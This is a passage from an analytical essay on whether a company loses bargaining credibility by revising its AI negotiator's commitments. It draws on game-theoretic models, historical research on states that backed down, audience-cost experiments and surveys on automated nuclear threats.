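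|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A change | 14% | $15.00 |
| 10% | No change | 69% | $19.90 |
| 50% | A change | 45% | $18.80 |
| 50% | No change | 56% | $19.40 |

A principal deciding whether to revise its agent should compare what the port will believe after a change with what it will believe after no change, because the port will move from its original 50% either way. The credibility cost at the next port is therefore $4.90 a container when firm principals rarely change their agents, and about 60 cents when updates are common.

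Suppose correcting a bad limit saves the line $9 a container in the current dispute, and ten other ports of the same size hear about it. If firm principals rarely change their agents, the correction costs the line $49 elsewhere, so it leaves the limit in place. If such changes are common, the correction costs about $6, so the line makes it.

These percentages are invented, and how often companies replace their models would have to be measured. The rates would also shift as principals learned how ports interpret changes. If updates hide retreats well, flexible principals will time their retreats to coincide with updates. If their rate of change rose from 60% to 90% while the firm principals' rate stayed at 50%, a port's belief that a principal was firm would drop to 36% after it saw a change. Firm principals might also put off harmless updates until the dispute was over, for fear of looking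 weak. A change would then be even stronger evidence of flexibility, because a smaller share of the principals making one would be firm.

Ports can also learn from an agent's refusals. In *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, Dekel (1990) studied two rounds of talks in which both sides make their offers at the same time. He had in mind agents who must confer with their principals before departing from an offer. If a side turns down a deal that everyone expected it to take, the other side infers that it plans to demand more in the second round, which makes refusing attractive. For a fixed sum of money, an immediate deal is stable only if waiting for the second round would destroy more than half the sum's value, so patient bargainers waste time. With three rounds, the inference is less clear because the refusal might be about the second round or the third, and an immediate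 deal can then be stable.

### When the rival can't see the instructions

So far we have assumed that the port knows about the change. In practice, it sees the agent's offers but rarely the instructions behind them, and economists have asked whether hidden instructions can bind anyone.

In an example from Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2009), a rival makes a single offer, worth either $1 or $3 to the principal, who gets nothing by refusing. Without a contract, the principal would accept $1, so the rival offers $1. But the principal can first sign a contract with a third party. The paper keeps this contract abstract, but we can think of it as an insurance policy that pays the principal $2 if the talks fail. The principal would now refuse $1 and take the insurance money, but would still accept $3. A rival that knows about the policy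 therefore offers $3, and the insurer never has to pay. Schelling noticed a real arrangement of this sort, in which unions pool their strike funds and each union then has less visible reason to avoid a strike.

Whether the policy helps depends on who can see it and who can change it:

| Can the rival see the policy? | Can the principal and insurer change it after the offer? | What the rival offers |
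|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | $3 |
| No | No | $3 or $1, depending on what it expects |
| Yes or no | Yes, and both know what the rival offered | $1 |
| No | Yes, but the insurer doesn't know what the rival offered | $3 or $1, depending on what it expects |

The third row is the damaging one. Suppose the rival offers $1 and the principal is about to refuse, which would cost the insurer $2. The insurer can pay the principal $1.50 to accept instead. The principal then gets $2.50 instead of $2, and the insurer saves 50 cents. The rival can foresee this, so it offers $1. Banning changes in the policy wouldn't solve the problem, because the insurer and the principal could agree to drop the ban too. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) points out that courts don't usually stop the parties to a contract from replacing it when both want to.

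In the fourth row, the commitment holds because the insurer can't verify the offer. The principal reports an offer of $1 and asks the insurer for $1.50 to accept it. If the real offer is $3, the principal will accept anyway and the insurer will owe nothing. So the insurer can reasonably refuse to pay, and if the offer really is $1, the principal turns it down.

A third party's ignorance of what the rival did protects a commitment only when releasing the principal might leave the third party worse off. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's second example, the principal gains $1 by backing down and can give the third party 50 cents of it. The third party comes out ahead whatever the rival did, so it agrees without needing to know.

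Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, found the same pattern in a different setting. A company signs a contract with its workers that commits it to high production, to deter a competitor from entering the market. If the company and its workers have the same information, the contract does not deter the competitor, because they will rewrite it once the competitor enters. If one of them has private information, they may be unable to agree on a cut in production, so the threat to keep production high can remain credible.

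An AI negotiator that a company runs for itself is very close to the third row. The line can edit the agent's brief without anyone's consent, and a full transcript shows what the port offered. With a human salesperson, head office may not be able to tell whether the customer is really refusing to pay more or the salesperson wants an easier target. That doubt makes head office slow to change the target, which makes the target more believable. A full transcript removes the doubt. The instructions are more binding if a change needs the agreement of an outsider, such as an insurer or a software supplier, who can't verify what happened and stands to lose by agreeing.

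In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) examined hidden contracts more generally and found that, in the basic case, hiring an agent on secret terms gives the principal no outcome that it couldn't have reached by playing for itself. The exception is when the contract has features that the principal needs for other reasons, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, because these may also commit the agent. For an AI negotiator, the other reason might be security. If the line keeps a hard limit because it worries that someone could trick the agent into overpaying, the port can believe in the limit without seeing it, since the line would have wanted it whoever was on the other side.

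Even when the terms of a delegate's contract are secret, the rival may be able to see that the principal has hired one. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that this can be enough to make the rival concede. In their example, the rival can offer $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. It will offer $5 only if it is at least 80% sure that the delegate has orders to refuse $1. Because the principal has no reason to pay a delegate to do what it would have done itself for free, the rival concludes that the delegate has such orders and offers $5. This reasoning applies poorly to AI negotiators. A company may use one because it is cheaper than a person, so a rival that sees it is facing software learns little about the software's orders. Koçkesen and Ok also limit their claim to cases where renegotiation is costly or restricted.

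A port might also get an imperfect view of the instructions, perhaps from a leak or from patterns in the agent's offers. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second party observes removes the advantage of committing first. If the port is already sure what the line has done, it will treat any contrary signal as an error, so the line gains nothing by committing. But *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* showed that this result depends on ruling out random choices. If the parties can randomise, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium that preserves almost all of the advantage when the noise is small. An experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* also found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. An imperfect view is probably a smaller problem for the line than the port's doubt about whether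 the instructions will last.

Secrecy therefore protects the line's reputation when it revises the limit, but it also weakens the limit from the first day. It hides a revision less well from the port in the dispute than from other ports, because that port can see the agent's offers change. If the two companies negotiate again next year, the port will already have inferred that the line revised its limit.

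### Whether there is any credibility left to lose

Every port knows that the line can easily retrain its AI negotiator or edit its instructions, so a sensible port might have ignored the $40 limit from the start. In that case, the line loses nothing by changing the limit.

The objection is right that easily edited instructions commit nobody, as the insurance example shows. But the port still has to guess whether the line will change the agent's instructions, even if it knows the line can. Human negotiators have always been able to call head office for new instructions. In Abreu and Gul's model, everyone knows that a flexible party can concede at any moment, but reputation still matters because nobody can tell from outside which parties are flexible. The port already allows for a possible retreat when it estimates how likely the line is to hold firm, but unless that estimate is zero, seeing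 the line retreat can lower it further.

How much the line can still lose by changing its agent depends partly on the port. Suppose firm principals change their agents in 10% of disputes, flexible ones do so in 60%, and ports initially see only a 5% chance that the line is firm. If the line holds out, that estimate rises to about 11%. If it changes its agent, the estimate falls below 1%. At a port with a 10% chance of being obstinate, the line can expect $15 a container either way, so the objection is correct and the line should fix its agent. At a port with only a one in a thousand chance of being obstinate, the line can expect about $20.75 after holding out and $15 after a change. *Reputational Bargaining* credits Roger Myerson with an earlier result for the extreme case, in which only one side might be obstinate and both are patient. The side that might be obstinate then gets close to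 its full demand.

A public promise not to change the limit can also bind the line, even if the brief is easy to edit, because breaking the promise would hurt the line at other ports. But such promises don't always hold. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe work by Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard on principals that announce a contract and can then secretly rewrite it. In that work, whether the announcement still had any effect depended on the kind of competition between the parties.

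The value of a promise also depends partly on whether others expect such promises to be kept. If ports expect every shipping line to break them, the ports learn nothing new when one does, so the lines have no reason to keep their promises and the expectation comes true. Historical and experimental evidence is needed to show whether bargainers form reputations of this kind.

If the ports attribute the stubbornness to one version of the software, the line can erase that reputation and start again by replacing the version. A new model changes little if they attribute the stubbornness to the company's management. The credibility argument holds only in the second case, which seems more natural when the company itself announced the limit.

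Schelling suggested another solution, in which institutions would specialise in holding other people's commitments and depend for their business on a reputation for never renegotiating. Nobody could persuade such an institution to release a client from a commitment, because one release would damage its standing with all its other clients. The institution could make an AI negotiator's limit believable even if a rival gave no weight to the line's own word, but it would also make a mistaken limit very hard to correct.

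Technology might let AI systems prove their commitments directly, and some recent theory builds on that possibility. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who contest a resource. Before the talks, each can bind itself to rules for how it will bargain, including conditional ones such as accepting less if the other side has made a certain commitment. They then exchange demands and either agree or lock in incompatible positions. The paper's examples of capabilities that AIs might develop include letting others verify a commitment with interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings. If a port could check that the line's agent was locked at $40, it would have no reason to doubt the limit.

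DiGiovanni's model assumes that all commitments are fully credible. Only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part, and the model leaves out the strategic choices of the humans who develop the agents. DiGiovanni calls these simplifications significant and plans to relax them later, though he doubts that imperfect credibility would change much about which measures against AI conflict look most promising. The simplifications matter more for the question of revision, since they leave out a developer who could still change Alice's demand but hesitates because other bargainers are watching.

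## The historical record of states that backed down

If bargainers learn from one another's retreats, a shipping line that gives way at one port should face tougher demands at the next. AI negotiators are too new to have a record that could test this, but governments have threatened each other and backed down for centuries, often while other governments watched. Political scientists still disagree about whether retreating harmed the governments that backed down.

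### Why a retreat might cost nothing

Jonathan Mercer concluded in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He studied three European crises from the decade before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina.

His explanation comes from social psychology. We tend to attribute an opponent's behavior to its character when we dislike what it did, and to its circumstances when we like it. A government is glad to see its opponent back down, so it attributes the retreat to the situation, perhaps that the opponent's army wasn't ready. The situation will be different next time, so the retreat is a poor guide to what the opponent will do. If the opponent stands firm, the government dislikes this and attributes it to a stubborn character. By this reasoning, a state can become known among its adversaries for toughness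 but not for weakness.

A port that reasoned this way would conclude that the shipping line moved from $40 to $46 because ships were waiting offshore, and it would expect another hard fight next year. The line could then correct its AI negotiator with almost no damage to its reputation.

*The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) examines how German leaders judged British and French threats during appeasement in the 1930s. They believed the threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, regardless of whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. In a later book, Press added the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba and argued again that leaders look at an opponent's power and at what it has at stake now.

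If Press is right, the credibility argument fails. The line loses nothing by revising its agent's commitment, because ports don't consult its history. For the same reason, its reputation can't have made the $40 limit believable in the first place. The port would have looked only at what the line could afford and how badly it needed to unload.

### What happened next to states that yielded

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argued that the sceptics had looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. A government can count another country's tanks, but it has to estimate how much that country cares about a dispute, partly from what the country did before. A leader who has learned from several retreats that a rival cares little about its colonies may say only that the rival has no real interest in them. A historian who reads his words will then attribute his judgement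 to the rival's present interests, although it came from the rival's past conduct.

Timing can also lead historians to underestimate the influence of earlier disputes. During a crisis, leaders mostly discuss fresh news, such as troop movements or the latest offer. What they learned from those disputes has already affected their decision to start the crisis.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo illustrate both points with Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Mendez, thought that Britain had preferred deals to force ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. He wrongly concluded that it would not fight for the islands. The Argentines discussed these precedents before the invasion, so a study of only the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered.

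Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted later challenges rather than reading meeting minutes. Their dataset covers 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, including threats and displays of force as well as actual fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other and whether the target had recently backed down.

They counted a country as having backed down only if it yielded without using force, because a country that fights and loses might look brave rather than weak, as Egypt did after its 1973 war with Israel. They gave a country the full bad mark in the year after it yielded and reduced the mark by a tenth each year, so that it disappeared after a decade. They also controlled for the two countries' power, alliances and forms of government, the distance between them, and how many disputes the target had recently been in, since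 a country that is often in disputes has more chances both to yield and to face new challenges.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding for ten years | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the country to which the target had yielded | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than fifteen times as likely |
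| No military victory for ten years, against a victory last year | 50% more likely |

The 60% figure matters most for an AI negotiator's principal because most of the feared loss in the port dispute comes from the other ports, which correspond to the countries that only watched. Those countries did respond to a retreat, though less strongly than the country that had won the concession.

The territorial result suggests that onlookers learn mainly about how a state might act in similar disputes. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on new territorial challenges. The pattern also appeared in disputes over forms of government but not in disputes over policy, perhaps because policy disputes are so varied. By analogy, a shipping line that conceded on handling fees might expect tougher demands on handling fees, but less change in its talks about fuel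 or insurance.

These are large relative effects on a rare event. The dataset contains about a dozen disputes a year worldwide, so most countries will not challenge a state that has backed down. A government with many potential challengers still has reason to worry, as does a shipping line that calls at two hundred ports.

Earlier statistical work had more mixed results. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite studies by Paul Huth and colleagues, who repeatedly found that conciliatory states fared worse in later dealings with the same opponent. But those studies often found that bullying an opponent also backfired, which is hard to explain if toughness simply earns respect. Joseph Grieco found that states that had failed to use force faced more challenges from the same opponent, while states that had suffered a defeat faced fewer.

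A sceptic who replied to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks agreed that a state's record probably has some influence on potential adversaries, but rejected the stronger claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

All of this evidence concerns military disputes, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data end in 2001. It can't settle whether the United States taught other governments to hold out when it postponed or softened its tariff threats in 2025. That case would be a closer parallel to a dispute over port fees but hard to interpret, since a government might hold out because it had seen earlier reversals or because it knew the tariffs would hurt American buyers too.

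### Why the retreats on record are a biased sample

States choose which threats to make and which to abandon, so the harm from backing down is difficult to measure. The historical record can overstate or understate it.

Suppose ten shipping lines each have a stubborn AI negotiator, and correcting it would save each line $5 million. The damage to their reputation would cost six of them $1 million each and the other four $10 million each. If they all know this, the six correct their agents and the four don't. A researcher who studies the corrections finds an average loss of $1 million and concludes that backing down costs little, but the average across all ten lines would have been $4.6 million. The researcher never sees the four lines that left their agents uncorrected for fear of losing credibility, which are the cases we would expect if the argument about unrevised agents is right.

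The same thing happens earlier, when a government decides whether to make a threat. A government that would suffer badly from a failed threat will make fewer threats it might have to abandon.

Other kinds of selection make retreat look more harmful than it is. A state may yield because of a temporary weakness, such as unrest at home, and its rivals may challenge it the next year because of the same weakness, not because it retreated. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly dealt with this by comparing each pair of countries with itself in other years, and the effect remained. That comparison accounts for lasting differences between countries but not for temporary weakness. Some of the doubling could therefore come from weakness that rivals could see but the dataset didn't record.

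Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, tried to avoid the problem by studying governments with the most to gain from building a reputation, rather than looking for damaged ones. After a change of leader or political system, rivals know little about how the new government will behave, so an early show of force should teach them the most. Wu and Wolford found that disputes were more likely to escalate to force just after such changes, and that the likelihood then fell over time where the countries could expect to clash again. Governments evidently behave as though a reputation is worth having, but this pattern doesn't show whether they are right.

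### Whether a leader's own public punishes retreat

A leader who backs down also has to answer to people at home. In a 1994 article, the political scientist James Fearon argued that these domestic audience costs help explain how international crises unfold. Giving up the disputed issue hurts a leader at any point in a crisis, but it does more harm after a public threat of force, because voters see the government's word lose credibility.

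On Fearon's account, this helps a leader in two ways. Accepting the risk of punishment shows the other side that the leader is serious. The risk can also change what the leader wants to do, since fighting may now be less damaging than a humiliating retreat. Schelling's union officials used the same tactic when they told their members to expect $2. Fearon expected it to work best for democracies, whose leaders are easier to punish. He also warned that if leaders on both sides lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that neither would have chosen at the start.

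Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the crises since 1945 for leaders whose publics had punished them for backing down. They found no clear example of the most convincing case, in which a public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for not carrying it out.

Suez was the closest they came to a clean test. Egypt nationalised the canal in July 1956. On 30 October, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to pull back from the canal and threatened to intervene with whatever force was needed. Egypt refused. The two powers bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but they very publicly failed to follow through, stopping within a week after the United States threatened to cut Britain off from dollars and credit.

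British voters didn't seem to mind that Britain stopped fighting in Egypt. In September, 49% opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops and 34% supported it. Just after the ceasefire, 53% approved of how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. In December, 53% thought Britain had been right to stop and 34% thought it should have kept fighting. Eden resigned in January because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

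The Iran hostage crisis hurt Jimmy Carter politically, but Snyder and Borghard doubt that the damage was an audience cost. By January 1980, 58% of Americans already wanted him to take stronger action to free the diplomats held in Tehran. He threatened military action later, in April. Voters who thought him weak before the threat were probably not punishing him for breaking his word.

Snyder and Borghard conclude that publics care mainly about national honour and whether a policy is sensible, and much less about whether a leader's deeds match earlier words. They also argue that leaders seldom make the kind of threat Fearon had in mind. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had earlier studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a commitment the threatener didn't already have. Leaders spoke of unspecified "grave consequences" and left themselves a way out. The historian Marc Trachtenberg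 was similarly sceptical about audience costs in a 2012 study of great-power crises.

More British voters opposed the Suez policy than supported it, so Britain's retreat can't show what happens when voters have no strong view. Fearon's defenders can reply that audience costs work by preventing empty threats, which leaves few to observe. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders are sometimes caught bluffing, and that a theory in which no leader ever risks punishment can't explain why anyone takes their threats seriously. I don't see how a handful of crises could settle this, but they do make it hard to believe that publics punish broken threats heavily and routinely.

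Domestic approval is also a poor guide to a state's standing abroad. Suez did Eden's party no lasting harm with British voters, but 26 years later Costa Mendez listed it first among his reasons to think that Britain wouldn't fight. Similarly, the shipping line's shareholders would probably be relieved if it edited its agent's brief and got the ships unloaded, so most of any loss would have to come from other ports.

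### Changing the leader and changing the model

The nearest historical precedent for a principal replacing its AI negotiator is a country replacing its leader, because the state stays the same while somebody new makes the decisions.

*Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) studied what happens when other countries blame a leader instead of a nation. Its example is Jordan, which refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan for years. When King Hussein died in 1999, they quickly offered his son money and trade, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed.

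In their model, two countries gain by cooperating, but each leader is tempted to cheat. Cooperation is worth 3 to a country in each period, and mutual cheating is worth 2. A leader who cheats a cooperative partner gets 4 once. The partner then refuses to cooperate until that leader has gone. Citizens will remove the leader if doing so costs them less than the cooperation they would regain. A leader who wants to stay in office can foresee this, and behaves if

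*δ* ≥ 1 / (1 + *V*).

Here *V* is the value the leader places on each period in office, and *δ* is the leader's patience, from 0 for someone who ignores the future to 1 for someone who values it as much as the present. If *V* is 4, a *δ* of only 0.2 is enough.

McGillivray and Smith say that their theory applies to firms as well as nations, but it fits AI negotiators badly. Software ordinarily gains nothing from staying in its post, so *V* is 0 and the required patience is 1, which no real bargainer has. Replacing software is also cheap. If ports forgave a shipping line whenever it replaced its model, the line could repeatedly let a model break an agreement and then replace the model. Sensible ports would therefore want more than a new model before treating the line as a new partner.

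Trade figures suggest that a change of leader does more to repair relations between states when the departing leader had more power. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) found that a new leader restored soured trade relations in autocracies, but had a much weaker effect in democracies, where institutions constrain leaders and trade changes little from one leader to the next.

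Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that countries whose leader had backed down and then left office were about as likely to face a challenge as countries whose leader had backed down and stayed. A change of leader did not appear to erase the country's reputation for backing down. In an experiment in *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, however, people judged a new leader's resolve independently of what the predecessor had done.

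Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) offer a way to reconcile such findings. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, they argue that a reputation attaches to whoever has the most influence over the decision. They asked 1,804 people to predict whether a fictional country would back down, and varied its past conduct, whether it had since changed leaders, and how much the leader controlled foreign policy.

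When the leader had complete control over decisions and was still in office, a history of standing firm raised people's estimates of the country's resolve by 51 percentage points. When a different leader had been in charge at the time, it still raised them by 28 points, more than half as much. The change of leader mattered less when the leader had little control. A second experiment, about a confrontation between the United States and Iran, showed the same pattern with smaller leader effects. The participants were members of the American public recruited online, so the numbers are a rough guide at best to how a foreign ministry or a port authority would think.

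If ports reason in the same way, the line will mostly keep its reputation after a change of model, because the company remains in charge. The change should erase more of that reputation if the old model had wide discretion and ports knew it. That would help a line that wanted to disown an unreasonable demand, but it would help less with a reputation for giving in, because the company made that decision.

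Rivals also test new leaders. In *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007), successive leaders of a state may differ in their resolve, which rivals can't observe. A rival may therefore push a new leader to find out how much he or she will concede, while the leader has a reason to bluff. Amanda Licht told Binghamton University that the prospect of concessions from a weak newcomer tempts rivals so much that they risk a real conflict. *Same as the Old Boss*, which she wrote with Wu and Wolford, predicts that the danger is high when a new democratic leader has no ties to the predecessor's supporters.

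A new AI model under the same management resembles a successor with such ties. Ports may still test it with a few aggressive offers, especially if they suspect it behaves differently from the old one. But they already know the company, and a model has no career of its own to protect by looking tough.

The precedent is weakest on timing. Leaders usually leave office because of elections, illness or coups, which may have nothing to do with the dispute. A principal, however, chooses when to replace its negotiator. If it does so during a standoff, the port can infer something from the replacement itself, as it could not from a king's death.

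### The loss that leaders fear

Whether a principal revises its agent's commitments depends on the loss it expects from doing so, which may differ from the loss it would suffer. Even if Mercer and Press are right about rivals, leaders who believe otherwise may still refuse to back down.

There is much better evidence that leaders fear backing down will hurt their reputation than that it does. Renshon and colleagues quote their own review, which found that scholars agreed on one point, that leaders are often concerned and even "obsessed" with reputation. They also cite Snyder and Diesing, who found "massive evidence" that leaders think others judge their resolve from their past behaviour, but little evidence that leaders judge their opponents that way.

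Some of this talk may be for show. Harry Truman justified intervention in Korea by saying that inaction would invite aggression elsewhere, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that such arguments can help a leader win public support. Actions that risk lives and money are better evidence of sincere belief. In 1975, shortly after the American defeat in Vietnam, Gerald Ford responded aggressively to Cambodia's seizure of the container ship *Mayaguez* to demonstrate resolve. In a passage published by Dartmouth, Press writes that countries that fought wars for reputation wasted vast sums of money and thousands of lives.

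The same mistake could keep a bad AI negotiator in place. In the earlier example, the shipping line passed up a $2 million saving because its managers expected the damage to its reputation to cost $2.4 million. They assumed a 50% chance that ports that heard of the correction would see it as weakness. If the true chance is 25%, the expected loss is $1.2 million, and the company loses $800,000 by not making the correction.

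They would also have trouble discovering the error, because a company that never corrects its agent during a dispute doesn't learn how ports would have reacted to a correction. If the next dispute goes well, its managers may attribute that to their firmness.

States that fear looking weak can still back down. Britain worried a great deal about its prestige in 1956, but it halted its invasion of Suez within days once the pound was in danger. Leaders also keep their threats vague so that backing down is less embarrassing. A company with the same fear could avoid announcing its AI negotiator's limit.

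## Survey experiments on automated threats and on leaders who back down

Historians can study only the threats that leaders chose to make, and only the retreats of leaders who chose to risk having to back down. Survey researchers avoid that problem by inventing a crisis, randomly varying one detail and asking people how they would react. With enough participants, the groups that read different versions are otherwise alike, so that detail probably explains any large difference between their answers.

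Some survey experiments test whether people find a threat more believable when a machine will carry it out. Others measure how much approval a leader loses by making a threat and then dropping it.

### A nuclear threat in the hands of a computer

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked British adults and Members of Parliament to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, which Britain has promised to help defend as a fellow NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

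In the first study, in September 2023, 800 adults read one of two versions of a scenario. In the first version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the second, Russia's AI systems would make that decision instead, launching automatically if the country's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the second, Russia had also turned on the automated system.

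The idea comes from Schelling. Britain also has nuclear weapons, so a Russian launch could lead to Russia's own ruin, and a British minister might doubt that Putin would carry out the threat. A computer launches when its conditions are met, regardless of the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

People who read that the computer would decide rated the chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the red line 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to cross it, with 20% strongly opposed compared with 10.9% of those who read about Putin. Even so, between 42% and 47% in each group supported crossing the line. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article about the findings, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

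| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 MPs |
| Text states who makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Effect on support for crossing the red line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
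| Effect on perceived risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The accident result makes the first study harder to interpret. People might want to back down because they are sure the machine will carry out the threat, or because they fear it will launch by mistake if the crisis goes on. In an earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz estimated that belief in the threat accounts for just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line. Fear of accidents could explain some of the rest. That part of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to the port dispute, where a malfunctioning agent might cost both sides some money but wouldn't kill anyone.

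The MPs took part in October 2024. Because there were so few, each read both versions, in random order. Their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten people. But they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, so automation made them more cautious without making the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can reason with it, and preferred not to take the risk. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive a retreat more easily if the enemy had done something unprecedented. If the second explanation is right, an automated threat gives the rival an excuse for conceding. A port manager might find it easier to accept $40 if he could tell his board that he had been negotiating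 with software.

Participants also read in the scenario that intelligence agencies had confirmed Russia's system was on, proof a real principal would struggle to obtain. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a real government would be very unlikely to share its source code and would have a reason to bluff if automated threats worked. The first study's 12.3 points may therefore overstate what a government would gain by merely announcing that a machine was in charge.

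### Whether a possible override weakens the threat

The statement that a computer would make the final decision is relevant to AI negotiators because it seems to rule out revision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording might be too strong, since a real system could well have an override. They dropped it from the second study, along with the matching statement that Putin would make the final decision.

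An override should weaken the threat a good deal, as the power to dismiss the delegate did in Schelling's example. If NATO sent in its aircraft, a British minister who knew about the override might expect Putin to cancel the launch.

An automatic launch system would still make some difference, because a leader who hesitated would start a nuclear war instead of launching nothing. Cancelling an automatic launch may also look more like a retreat than not ordering one, so a leader worried about his reputation might be slower to cancel.

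In the second study, in February 2024, automation again raised the perceived chance of nuclear use. Its effect on willingness to cross the red line was in the same direction as before, but this time it was not statistically significant. People may have imagined an override and become bolder, but this result doesn't establish that.

The study can't establish that, because the new text didn't mention an override. It dropped one sentence but still described the response as completely automated, so many readers may have assumed that nobody could stop it. If they had imagined an override, they should have believed the threat less, but the effect on belief persisted.

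The studies are also hard to compare closely because they took place five months apart with different participants, who were not randomly assigned to the old or new wording. A significant result in one study and an insignificant result in the other also don't show that the two effects differ. Suppose the first effect were 9 points with a margin of error of 5, and the second were 4 points with a margin of error of 6. Only the first would be significant, but chance could easily explain the 5-point gap.

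A clean test would randomly assign people to three versions run at the same time. In one, nobody could stop the launch once NATO crossed the line. In another, Putin could cancel it at any moment. The third, like the second study, would not say whether he could cancel it. Comparing the first two would show how much an override weakens the threat, and the third would show what people assume when they aren't told. The MPs also read the shorter wording, so some of them may have assumed that Putin kept an override, which would help explain why they found the automated threat no more believable.

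### What a leader loses by dropping a threat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) gave the first direct evidence of audience costs. A nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour and won. Some read that the president stayed out of it, and others read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing.

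In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) reports that 49% of respondents disapproved of a president who made an empty threat, 16 points more than the 33% who disapproved of a president who stayed out. In his other experiments, the gap grew when the president escalated further before backing down.

Comparing a president who backs down with one who never made a threat combines the effects of making a threat and of failing to carry it out. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue that people may punish a leader for being inconsistent or for threatening force in the first place. They call the second penalty a belligerence cost.

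The distinction matters for revision because the two costs arise at different times. A principal incurs the belligerence cost when its agent makes the threat, and backing down later won't necessarily undo it. Only the inconsistency cost counts against changing the agent's stance later. A 16-point gap that included some belligerence cost would overstate the reason to leave the agent alone.

An experiment in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) allows a rough estimate of each part. They recruited 2,226 Americans online and split them into six groups. In some groups the president threatened to intervene against an invader, and in others the president promised to stay out. The president then kept this position or reversed it, in some cases because of new information.

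| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

Without new information, a president who threatened to send troops and then stayed out scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out as promised. A president who promised to stay out and then sent troops scored 12 points lower than one who sent them as threatened. If people dislike inconsistency equally in both cases and also dislike threats, the dislike of threats widens the first gap, because only the inconsistent president made a threat, and narrows the second, because only the consistent president did. On that assumption, inconsistency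 lowers the score by 17 points and the threat itself lowers it by 5.

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment, which again found a penalty for dropping a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out. People may object more to a leader who softens a position than to one who merely changes it. If so, a government could make its AI negotiator tougher during a dispute without losing much support at home, but would lose support by making it more flexible.

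The penalty for dropping a threat also appears outside the United States, though it seems smaller than the early experiments suggested. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated several international relations experiments in seven democracies. To test audience costs, they used a version of Kertzer and Brutger's design with about 2,000 people in each country.

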